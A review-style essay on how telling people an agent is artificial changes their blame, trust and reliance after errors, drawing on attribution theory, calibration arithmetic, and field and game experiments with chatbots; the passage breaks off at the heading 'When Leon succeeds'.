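# How disclosing that an agent is artificial affects blame and trust after errors

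## What disclosure, blame and trust mean, and what theory predicts

Identity disclosure means telling a person that the agent they are dealing with is artificial. The agent may be a chatbot on a company's website, a voice on the telephone or a program that gives medical advice, and people find it increasingly hard to tell such agents from human staff by the conversation alone. Public argument over the practice goes back to 2018, when Google's telephone assistant Duplex put human-sounding hesitations into its speech, and when California passed a law against commercial and political bots that mislead people about what they are. The agents have since become ordinary. By June 2026 almost half of US adults had used a generative AI chatbot, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

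Researchers in marketing, psychology and computer science have asked how disclosure changes people's opinion of an agent. After an error, a person has to decide both whether to depend on the agent again and whether anyone deserves blame, and these judgements can move in opposite directions.

For an experiment in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt wrote a chat in which a customer of a fictitious energy company is moving house and wants to transfer the electricity contract. "Leon" replies, finds the contract, and asks for the new address and the number of the new meter. The number the customer gives isn't in the system, so Leon asks the customer to check it. The customer gives the same number again, and Leon apologises and gives up. After the exchange, the researchers told half of the participants that Leon was a chatbot.

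A customer might learn that an agent is artificial before the chat starts, after it has failed, or never. A customer who knows beforehand can set expectations, keep the request simple or ask for a person. Learning it afterwards can only change how the customer understands the failure. A customer who is never told has to guess, and may well guess right. Participants whom Mozafari and colleagues left uninformed still rated Leon at 2.68 on a scale from 1 (automated chatbot) to 7 (human employee), against 2.14 among those who knew. An undisclosed agent is an artificial agent whose users have not been told that it is one, whether or not they suspect it.

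Leon's chat is also a service failure, an encounter in which a provider does not deliver what the customer came for. The name "Leon" is a small example of anthropomorphism, which can mean either attributing human traits to a machine or designing the machine to encourage people to do so.

### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three kinds of experiment as one. Some researchers keep the agent and its conduct fixed and vary only whether participants know that it is artificial. Others compare a machine with a human who makes the same error, and participants know which is which. A third group studies a person who admits using AI.

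The Leon experiment keeps the agent fixed and gives both groups the same chat to read, so any difference between them comes from the information and from what people make of receiving it. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) instead compared how consumers respond to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm and after one by a human employee. Participants in such an experiment don't discover anything about an agent they had been talking to.

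Disclosure changes blame less when people already suspect that the agent is artificial, so the difference in blame between a known human and a known machine does not show the size of the disclosure effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that customers blame a known human at 6 on some scale and a known machine at 4. Suppose also that customers who have been told nothing think there is a 70% chance that Leon is a bot, and that their blame follows this belief in proportion. They will then blame Leon at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. Telling them that Leon is a bot lowers blame to 4. This drop of 0.6 points is less than a third of the two-point difference between human and machine.

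Disclosure may also affect trust in a way that comparing a machine with a human cannot capture. A customer who learns that Leon is a bot also learns that the company chose to say so, or that it had kept quiet until then. Either could shift trust without changing the customer's opinion of bots. A customer could also easily be lenient with Leon but furious with the energy company, so it matters which one a study asks about. Srinivasan and Abi measured responses to the brand, reasoning that a manager, not the consumer, had decided to use the algorithm, while Mozafari and colleagues asked about trust in the conversational partner.

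Disclosure of AI use is a different act, in which a person or organisation says that it used AI to produce its work. For example, an accountant might tell a client that a language model drafted the tax advice. The accountant still chose the tool, could have checked the draft, and can apologise, pay compensation or lose the client. If the client then thinks less of the accountant, this may be because they suspect laziness, which is not evidence of how they would treat a chatbot that gave the same advice directly. A client's leniency towards a chatbot would not carry over to the accountant either.

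### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a willingness to depend on an agent. Researchers usually measure it through beliefs about the agent. Mozafari and colleagues divide these beliefs, as is common, into competence (the agent can do the job), integrity (it tells the truth) and benevolence (it acts in the customer's interest). Reliance is what a person does with the agent's output, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Trust and reliance often diverge, as when a customer distrusts a chatbot but follows its instructions because the telephone queue is an hour long.

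High trust is not desirable in itself, because people may trust an agent that is usually wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, distinguish trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, which consists of system properties such as reliability, and call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. They point out that researchers commonly ask for one overall trust rating without comparing it with the system's actual performance, so the rating cannot show whether trust was too high or too low. Even more detailed questions may not solve this. When 418 people in the UK judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions one case at a time, they had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

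Calibration has two parts, and disclosure could improve one and leave the other where it was. The expectation gap is the accuracy a person expects from the agent minus the accuracy it has. A customer who expects a chatbot to get 90 answers in 100 right, when it gets 80 right, has a gap of ten points. Discrimination concerns single answers:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

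*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls the two shares hit rate and false alarm rate, terms from signal detection theory. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which is stricter than requiring them to rely on advice the right amount on average.

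For example, an agent might give 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of both kinds | 72 | 18 | 74 | 0 |
| Accepts 70% of both kinds after disclosure | 56 | 14 | 62 | 0 |
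| Spots some of the errors | 72 | 8 | 84 | 50 points |

The user who accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers makes 74 correct decisions, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. If this user learns that the agent is artificial, grows more careful, and accepts only 70% of both, correct decisions fall to 62 (56 right answers accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected). Discrimination is still zero, because the user rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. The user who accepts 72 right and 8 wrong answers makes 84 correct decisions, and is the only one of the three to do better than someone who accepts everything, who would make 80.

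The expectation gap would not have shown any of this. If the user accepts as many answers as they expect to be right, disclosure has replaced an overestimate of ten points with an underestimate of ten points. The error is the same size, but the user makes twelve more wrong decisions. Even an accurate expectation does not ensure good decisions. A user who knows that 80 answers are right, but accepts 80 at random, will on average accept 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions.

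In general, for an agent whose answers are right with probability *p*, and a user who accepts a share *a* of right and wrong answers alike, the share of correct decisions is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1)

At *p* = 0.8, each ten-point drop in acceptance reduces the number of correct decisions by six in a hundred. When the agent is wrong more than half the time, lower acceptance increases the number of correct decisions. If the agent gives 40 right answers in 100, for example, a fall in acceptance from 90% to 70% raises correct decisions from 42 to 46. Whether indiscriminate caution helps therefore depends on the agent's accuracy, which people cannot learn from the words "this is a chatbot".

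*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel in real data, except that acceptance rose. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were fair, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. All of them knew the adviser was an AI, but they saw different amounts of its workings. Some saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% in the group with the least information to 66.9% in the group with the most. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, was about 12 points in the first group and 13 in the second. The score improved because people agreed more often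 with a system that was usually right, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the extra information taught them to spot errors.

Researchers can also measure calibration from stated confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They measured the expectation gap by grouping ratings of similar confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaging those differences with more weight on groups with more ratings. They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on discrimination when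 they read the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at picking out the errors. The figures are dated because the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, but the distinction between the two measures still holds.

A model's confidence scores can likewise be well calibrated on average without reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) includes a simulation of such a model, which answers wrongly a quarter of the time. Discarding its low-confidence answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong also discarded 52% of the correct ones. Disclosing that an agent is artificial gives people at most some evidence about its error rate, and no evidence about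 which answers are wrong, because the disclosure applies equally to every answer. If disclosure helps people tell right answers from wrong ones at all, it must do so indirectly, for instance by making them check.

### Blame, forgiveness and the benchmark problem

Blame is a negative moral judgement of a party for an outcome. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish it from several related responses. A person can call a broken window bad without blaming anyone, and can be angry at the weather. Blame requires an agent. It also requires what they call warrant, which means that whoever blames must be able to give grounds, such as that the agent knew of the risk or had a duty to prevent it. People accept that someone may call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but they expect reasons for the claim that a person deserves blame.

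Blame also differs from causation and from legal liability. Leon's reply caused the customer's trouble, but the customer may blame the energy company. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an AI system is not a legal person under current American tort law, so it cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. Judgements about one do not carry over to another. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), on AI-assisted bail decisions, reports that the link between judgements of causality and blame did not extend to judgements of liability. Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over an automated system's failure, and Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. An example would be the employee who takes over Leon's chat and gets shouted at over a gap in the meter database.

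Forgiveness is a reduction in anger, complaint or punishment after an error. It need not change how often people expect the agent to err, so a customer can feel calm about Leon and still be certain that Leon will fail again.

If disclosure makes people more forgiving, calling the extra forgiveness "inflated" requires a standard of comparison. One of two plausible standards is how people react to an equal error by a human. For the errors to be equal, they must do the same harm, the human must have had the same information and the same chance to get it right, and the customer must have the same route to redress. If customers still punish the machine less, they are treating the two differently, but they might be too harsh on the human. A researcher who calls the leniency inflated has assumed that the reaction to the human is fair.

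The alternative is the reaction that the true risk of recurrence would justify. If the meter database lacks a whole street, Leon will fail every customer who moves there until someone repairs the database, while a clerk who mistyped a digit will probably type the next one correctly. Customers who get angry at the clerk but not at Leon are then reacting more strongly to the error that is less likely to recur. But if the company repaired the database the same afternoon, their mild reaction to Leon's error was about right.

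The recurrence standard suits trust and reliance, which concern future performance. It suits blame less well, because a company that knew about the missing street and did nothing may deserve blame even after the repair. Blame should be judged by whether the customer had grounds for it and whether the same grounds would count against a human. A fair test must also add up the blame on all parties, because customers who blame Leon less and the company more by the same amount have not become more forgiving overall.

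### What the theories predict after an error

Attribution theory is the usual starting point. An attribution is a person's judgement of what or who caused an outcome, whether it could have been controlled, and whether it will recur. Weiner (2018), in *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, reviews the version of the theory he has long advocated. In it, when something bad and unexpected happens, people look for the cause and judge it on three dimensions: locus (whether it lies inside or outside the person who acted), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have acted otherwise). These judgements shape what people feel and expect, which in turn shapes what they do.

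The stability of a failure's cause governs what people expect next time. A wrong guess at a coin toss barely changes their forecast of the next guess, because they put it down to luck, whereas failure at a task of skill lowers the forecast. The controllability of the cause governs anger. People get angry at a gifted student who fails through lack of work, but sympathize with a student who fails through lack of aptitude. *Attributional Thoughts about Consumer Behavior* (Weiner, 2000) applies the same dimensions to shoppers. Stability affects how satisfied they expect to be with a product in future, and controllability affects whom they hold responsible and whether they retaliate.

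The theory predicts that customers who learn Leon is a bot will be less angry about an error but also less likely to come back. A customer who thinks Leon is a human clerk can suppose that the clerk was careless, which is controllable and provokes anger, and perhaps that the clerk was having a bad day, which will pass. Neither explanation fits if the customer learns that Leon is a bot. A program cannot try harder, so the customer should be less angry at Leon. But a defect in a program looks lasting, so the customer should expect the same failure next time.

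Two things can change this result. First, Weiner notes that people classify the same cause differently; some see effort as a fixed trait and others as a passing state. Customers may also disagree about software, with one expecting the code to keep repeating its mistakes and another expecting an update next week. Second, someone else may have been able to control a cause that Leon could not. Weiner gives the example of a student who gets a poor grade from an unfair teacher, where only the teacher controls the unfairness. The energy company chose to put a bot in the chat, so customers who are less angry at Leon may be angry at the company instead.

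Mozafari and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same theory. They argue that a customer who does not know that Leon is a bot cannot identify the cause of the failure, and that disclosure raises trust by ending the search for a cause and making the frustration easier to cope with. But ending the search may not raise trust, because in Weiner's sequence the expectations and emotions come afterwards and depend on which cause the person has found. A customer who decides that Leon failed because bots cannot do the task has a complete explanation but little reason to trust the bot.

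Mind perception theory holds that people ascribe minds to others along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to intend and to act, which includes self-control, judgement and memory. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel states such as hunger, fear or pleasure. Bower's *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes the survey behind this division, in which volunteers compared characters such as a frog, a baby, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot. The volunteers thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and they were most reluctant to hurt characters high in experience.

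From this, Srinivasan and Abi predict that people perceive less agency in an algorithm than in a human, so they hold it less responsible for the harm an error causes and respond less negatively to the brand. The effect on the brand is surprising because it means that using an algorithm partly protects the company that deployed it. They expect less leniency for an algorithm with a human name or face, because it seems to have more of a mind. A disclosed "Leon" should therefore fare worse than a disclosed "automated meter service" after the same error. Their experiments compared machines with humans, so applying the theory to disclosure also requires assuming that people who don't know Leon is artificial perceive more agency in it than people who do. That is likely for customers who thought Leon was a clerk. For those who had already guessed that it was artificial, the theory predicts that disclosure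 has next to no effect.

The path model of blame, from Malle and colleagues, breaks the judgement into questions that people tend to take in order:

1. Has something violated a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, there may be anger or sadness, but blame has no target.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally? If so, blame depends on the agent's reasons.
4. If it was unintentional, did the agent have an obligation to prevent it?
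5. Could the agent have prevented it, which requires both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it?

People follow this order by default, but they skip steps when they already know the answer. Some events, such as a school shooting, make most of the answers clear at once.

Leon's failure is unintentional, so blame depends on obligation and capacity, and on whether Leon is eligible for blame. An agent is eligible for moral blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. People excuse infants on this ground. If a customer puts chatbots in the same class, disclosure removes all blame from Leon and leaves the customer looking for another agent to blame. The company fits well because it had an obligation to its customer and the capacity to employ a person or connect the right database. Disclosure may even strengthen this judgement, because people blame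 more when they can easily imagine an alternative that would have prevented the harm, and a customer who knows that no human was involved can easily think that one should have been.

This contradicts mind perception theory as Srinivasan and Abi apply it, in which the company benefits from the machine's lack of agency. The path model is also compatible with no leniency. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* found that people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree, and explains this through the model's early step, since participants saw both as causes of the outcome and therefore blamed both. So the model alone does not predict how people will treat a bot, but it identifies the beliefs that would determine this, which researchers can measure. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with mock jurors, turning causality, intent, obligation and capacity into yes-or-no questions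 about the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

The path model suggests that the timing of disclosure may matter. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the model, new information can revise an earlier assessment and send the judgement down another path. A customer who has spent ten minutes blaming a lazy clerk would have to revise that judgement on learning that the clerk was artificial, while a customer who knew from the start would never have formed it. Whether people revise fully is an empirical question, so researchers have reason not to pool studies of early and late disclosure.

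People will not necessarily be lenient towards machines, because they may expect machines not to make certain mistakes. A customer who assumes that software does not make clerical mistakes will be surprised when it makes one, and Weiner argues that people search for the causes of bad events especially when those events are unexpected. This is one explanation for algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err.

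A large loss of trust after one error can be rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer thinks a bot has a 90% chance of working, in which case it errs 1% of the time, and a 10% chance of being broken, in which case it errs 50% of the time. The customer thinks a clerk has a 90% chance of being competent and erring 10% of the time, and a 10% chance of being incompetent and erring 50% of the time. The customer therefore expects the bot to be right 94% of the time and the clerk 86%. After one error by each, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the bot is broken rises to 85% and the chance that the clerk is incompetent rises to 36%. Expected accuracy falls 37 points for the bot, to 57%, and 10 points for the clerk, to 76%. The bot's falls further because the customer thought a working bot was so unlikely to err.

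The prediction reverses if customers expect little of chatbots, because they then learn little from a failure. Mozafari and colleagues assume that many customers do expect little, at least when the request matters to them. If so, disclosure before an error should soften the disappointment that follows. The prediction therefore depends on what people believe about the particular agent they are dealing with, and that belief will have shifted as chatbots improved. Participants in a 2020 experiment and a 2026 experiment may start with different expectations even if the script is the same.

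Customers may also take the company's admission that Leon is a bot as a sign of honesty. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that disclosure after a failure raised trust in their experiment because it works like an implicit apology. If they are right, the gain should appear in beliefs about integrity and benevolence but not competence, since disclosure doesn't help Leon find the meter. Such a gain would count as forgiveness in the sense used here. It would make trust better calibrated only if honesty about identity went along with reliable answers.

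Sincerity is also a weak explanation in some cases, because disclosure is a sign of sincerity only if insincere companies would not disclose. Customers can therefore infer much less about a company from a notice the law requires of every company than from one it volunteers. Late disclosure also reveals that the company stayed silent earlier. A customer who learns only after the failure that Leon was a bot might think "at least they told me" or "they let me believe otherwise", and the theory does not predict which.

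These accounts are easiest to tell apart in an experiment that separately measures anger at the agent, how likely people think the error is to recur, and their reaction to the company. A single rating of trust or satisfaction would combine responses that several of the accounts predict will change in opposite directions.

| Theory | Anger or blame at the agent after disclosure | Expected recurrence | Reaction to the company |
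|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution theory | Falls, since a bot could not have tried harder | Rises if the fault looks lasting, falls if it looks temporary | Worsens if the company could have prevented the failure |
| Mind perception | Falls, but less for a humanlike bot | No prediction | Improves, as the agent seems less responsible |
| Path model of blame | Falls if people think a bot cannot follow norms; otherwise little change | No prediction | Worsens if people see an obligation and a capacity to prevent the error |
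| Violated expectations | Rises if people expected near-perfection, falls if they expected little | Rises sharply after high expectations, hardly after low ones | No prediction |
| Openness as sincerity | Falls | No change, since competence is not at issue | Improves if disclosure looks voluntary, worsens if it looks like belated candour |

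## Disclosure before any error: field and behavioural experiments

How far trust falls after an error depends partly on how high it was before. Suppose customers rate their trust in an undisclosed agent at 6 and in a disclosed one at 4, and both ratings drop to 3 after the same error. Customers end up trusting both agents equally little, so the smaller fall for the disclosed agent, one point instead of three, need not mean they were more forgiving of it. To interpret a fall in trust, researchers need to know how disclosure affects trust while the agent is performing well.

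### Sales calls and freight calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured, so callers had little room to improvise. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers.

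Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. *Chatbots can help improve sales* (Fox School of Business, 2020), an announcement from Luo's university, adds that customers had no qualms about being rude once they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

The effect was weaker when the disclosure came late, because customers had already heard the offer and formed an opinion of the caller. But late disclosure preserves sales by withholding the information during the part of the call when customers could have used it. The late disclosure also followed a call that had gone well, unlike Leon's, so it provides little evidence about how customers react when they learn the truth after a failure.

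The effect was also weaker among customers who had experience with AI. Luo and colleagues could not assign that experience at random, so experienced customers may have differed in other ways. But if experience itself weakens the effect, the 2019 figure should overstate it today, because far more people have now used a chatbot.

A fall in purchases does not show whether trust became better or worse calibrated. Suppose the undisclosed chatbot sells to 20 customers in 100 and the disclosed one to 4. Disclosure protected the 16 lost buyers if most of them would have regretted the purchase, but they missed out if the product suited them. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to a subjective perception of machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling, which does not mean that customers should have bought. To find out, researchers would have to follow up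 the buyers, for example by counting cancellations.

A later field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to receive a call from one of six versions of a voice chatbot used by YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. In the plain version, the chatbot greeted the driver, introduced itself as the dispatcher, asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, and described a load. If the driver asked about money, it said someone would discuss the price later. The disclosed version added a sentence to the greeting in which the chatbot called itself the company's AI customer service. Other versions added interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "that, uh", or both.

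The online appendix by Xu and colleagues gives the estimated change for each version, in percentage points, compared with the plain undisclosed call:

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
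| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure cut the response rate from about 85% to about 74%. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, more drivers hung up when they knew the caller was artificial. Yet disclosure had no detectable effect on the share of drivers interested in the load, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about two and a half percentage points. The most likely explanation is that most of the drivers who hung up would have turned the load down anyway. If so, the platform lost few deals by disclosing.

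The human-sounding speech helped even when the chatbot disclosed that it was artificial. UNC Kenan-Flagler describes the improvement as similar with and without disclosure, but this is true only of drivers' interest in the load, not of how often they responded. Drivers responded to the disclosed, human-sounding chatbot about as often as to the plain, undisclosed one, and less often than to the undisclosed, human-sounding one. The platform has since adopted the human-sounding speech. This may cause problems when the chatbot makes mistakes, because Srinivasan and Abi expect people to be less lenient towards a humanlike agent that errs.

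The results of the two field experiments differ more than their headline figures suggest. Completed purchases fell by 79.7% in relative terms, while the share of drivers who responded in the freight experiment fell by 11 percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms. Drivers' interest in the load, the freight experiment's closest measure to a purchase, did not fall.

One probable reason is that the calls had different purposes. A sales agent asks people to spend money, and they decide partly on how knowledgeable the agent seems. The freight chatbot offered paid work, and a person would settle the price, so drivers had little need to trust it. Mozafari and colleagues examine the related possibility that disclosure does more harm when the service is critical to the customer. The drivers also had an existing relationship with the platform, and *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*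 gives some reason to think this matters. In that field experiment, a company used AI to give employees feedback on their work. The feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered productivity, though less for those who had been with the firm longer.

The wording may also have affected the results. The Chinese phrase in the freight call literally means "intelligent customer service", and the chatbot then called itself the dispatcher, so some drivers may have missed the disclosure. Others may have recognised the plain version as a machine without being told. The year alone cannot explain much. The freight results appeared in a journal in 2026, but *Chatbots in Logistics*, a working paper, had already reported the experiment in December 2022. Both experiments therefore tested scripted callers that predate the current language-model voice agents.

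### When people already know

Disclosure can only change people's opinions if it tells them something they didn't know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with a modern language model in July 2026. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. A third of the participants saw no disclosure, while another third saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both labelling the content as AI-generated. The chatbot was identical in every group and received no information about which group a participant was in.

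The label made no practical difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and the label had similarly little effect on how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Participants did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

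The remaining third of the participants saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim of persuading them. This cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points. It also increased support for penalties against the campaign behind the chatbot, which the identity label alone had not done. Disclosure therefore did affect participants when it told them something new.

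This result does not overturn the one from the sales calls. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could go on, whereas a customer on a sales call can hang up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design cannot show whether disclosure stops people from engaging in the first place, which is how it hurt the freight chatbot. A typed conversation full of polished facts is also easier to recognise as machine-made than a voice on the telephone. Disclosure may still tell people something new when a voice agent passes for human. A sales-call experiment with a current voice model would show how much of the 2019 effect remains.

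### Cooperation with partners labelled as AI

Games played for money show how people treat a partner, not just how they rate one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets none. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating earn much more than two who keep defecting.

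Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot that learned as it played. They told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was a bot and told the rest the opposite. This let them separate the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of being told that the partner was one.

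People cooperated more with bots (46% of rounds) than with humans (41%). But whichever partner they really had, they cooperated about ten percentage points less if they thought it was a bot, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. In a game like this, a person who expects a bad partner is partly to blame for a bad result. Among people who played bots, those who cooperated more also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), which suggests, but does not prove, that caution cost people money. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this did not change how they behaved.

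The label made no significant difference in the first round. It did in the second and third, both when the partner had cooperated and when the partner had defected. People seem to have started out about equally willing to cooperate, then given supposed bots less credit for cooperating. A defection is a deliberate choice at the other player's expense, so people's reactions to it are not evidence of how they would react to an error.

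The gap did not close over fifty rounds, but this may be partly due to how the bot was programmed. It kept a running estimate of its expected payoff and became less likely to seek mutual cooperation as that estimate fell. People who knew they were playing a bot defected more, so the estimate fell further with them. In later rounds, the disclosed bot therefore no longer behaved exactly like the undisclosed one. The ten-point gap is also between people told they were playing a bot and people told they were playing a human, so it probably overstates how disclosure would affect people who would otherwise have been told nothing.

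The games took place in December 2017 and January 2018, but more recent games with language models also show a penalty. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues had 30 people play with GPT-4 Turbo three times, describing it differently each time. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds when they believed their partner was human and in 47.7% when they knew it was a language model. They were young, and three-quarters of them used such models almost every day, so familiarity had not removed the gap. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate of the gap's size.

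*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) offers much stronger evidence that the penalty persists. In the experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI to the others. In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. They took part in slightly fewer agreements (83.5% against 88.2%), but most of the loss came from worse terms. When players presented as human faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave the "human" an average of 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4.

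The gap hardly changed over ten rounds with the same partners. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, so a person who sends an AI to negotiate might get worse offers. Players could have offered the AI less without thinking it incompetent. They may have expected it to accept a poor offer, or felt that a machine has no claim to a fair one, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

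Yet people can cooperate well with a machine when they know it is one. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Cooperation with the AI was 49% without conversation and 84% when players could chat with it before each game. When they could chat before every round, participants cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than other participants did with a human. This difference was marginally significant and faded in the later games.

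Anwar and Georgalos compared an AI partner with a human one, not a disclosed AI with an undisclosed one, and their AI was unusually reliable and rarely defected first. Their experiment cannot show that conversation removes the penalty, because it had no group of humans who played each other in silence and so could not establish that there was a penalty to remove. People did use different strategies with the two partners. The most common strategy with a human was to copy the partner's last move, while with the AI it was to always cooperate. Always cooperating works well with a partner that almost never defects, but it would leave people open to exploitation by one that did.

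Disclosure may help a good agent in the long run, because people can only learn what AI partners are like if they know which partners are AI. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran three experiments in which 975 people chose partners in small groups of humans and language-model bots. The bots were more trustworthy than the humans, but participants did not learn to prefer them when their identity was hidden. When the bots were labelled, participants avoided them at first and then increasingly chose them. Here disclosure lowered initial trust but made trust better calibrated over time, which the sales and freight figures could not have shown.

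The same reasoning may explain why players in the bargaining game did not learn. The "AI" players were people, so they gave the others no reason to think better of AI than of humans. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, each participant had only one partner and could not compare a bot with a person. Experience seems to correct a prejudice against AI only when the AI is visibly better and people can compare it with a human.

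In the field experiments on teamwork in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), participants learned only after the task whether their partner was an AI. The paper suggests that people who mistake an AI for a human may perform worse, because they put effort into building a relationship that doesn't affect how the AI works.

### People who admit to using AI

Disclosing AI use has more consistently negative effects, but on trust in the person who used it rather than in an artificial agent. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied whether people trust someone less for disclosing AI use. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysis and art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell significantly in each, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research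 Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*.

Schilke and Reimann favour legitimacy as the explanation, meaning that using AI for the task seems improper. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust. Participants who viewed technology favourably or thought AI accurate still penalised the user, but less. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory also made no difference, although voluntary disclosure should earn more credit for candour. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it, so candour still had some value.

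*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which readers trusted a text equally with and without an AI label, but thought less of the qualifications and effort of the writer who had used AI. People can therefore lose trust in a writer who uses AI without thinking less of the AI's output, so the findings above do not imply that they would trust a disclosed chatbot less.

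The penalty isn't universal either. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment in which consumers responded better to advertisements when they knew ChatGPT had helped write them. Perhaps people judge a colleague's report by the personal effort behind it but don't judge advertisements that way.

Readers can suspect a writer of using AI even when the writer discloses nothing. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 readers with machine learning expertise to judge abstracts of research papers. Some abstracts were written by people, some by a language model, and some by people and then edited by the model. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, though they were confident that they could. They rated the edited abstracts highest, but their ratings also varied with who they believed had written the text, whether or not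 they were right.

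## Experiments that reveal or hide a failing chatbot's identity

The chatbots in the sales and freight calls worked as intended, so those experiments can't show how disclosure changes people's reactions to a mistake. To test that, researchers need a chatbot that fails in the same way with everyone, and they must tell only some people that it is a chatbot. Mozafari and colleagues ran this test with Leon, the energy company's chatbot, after first testing disclosure in a chat that went well.

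### When Leon succeeds

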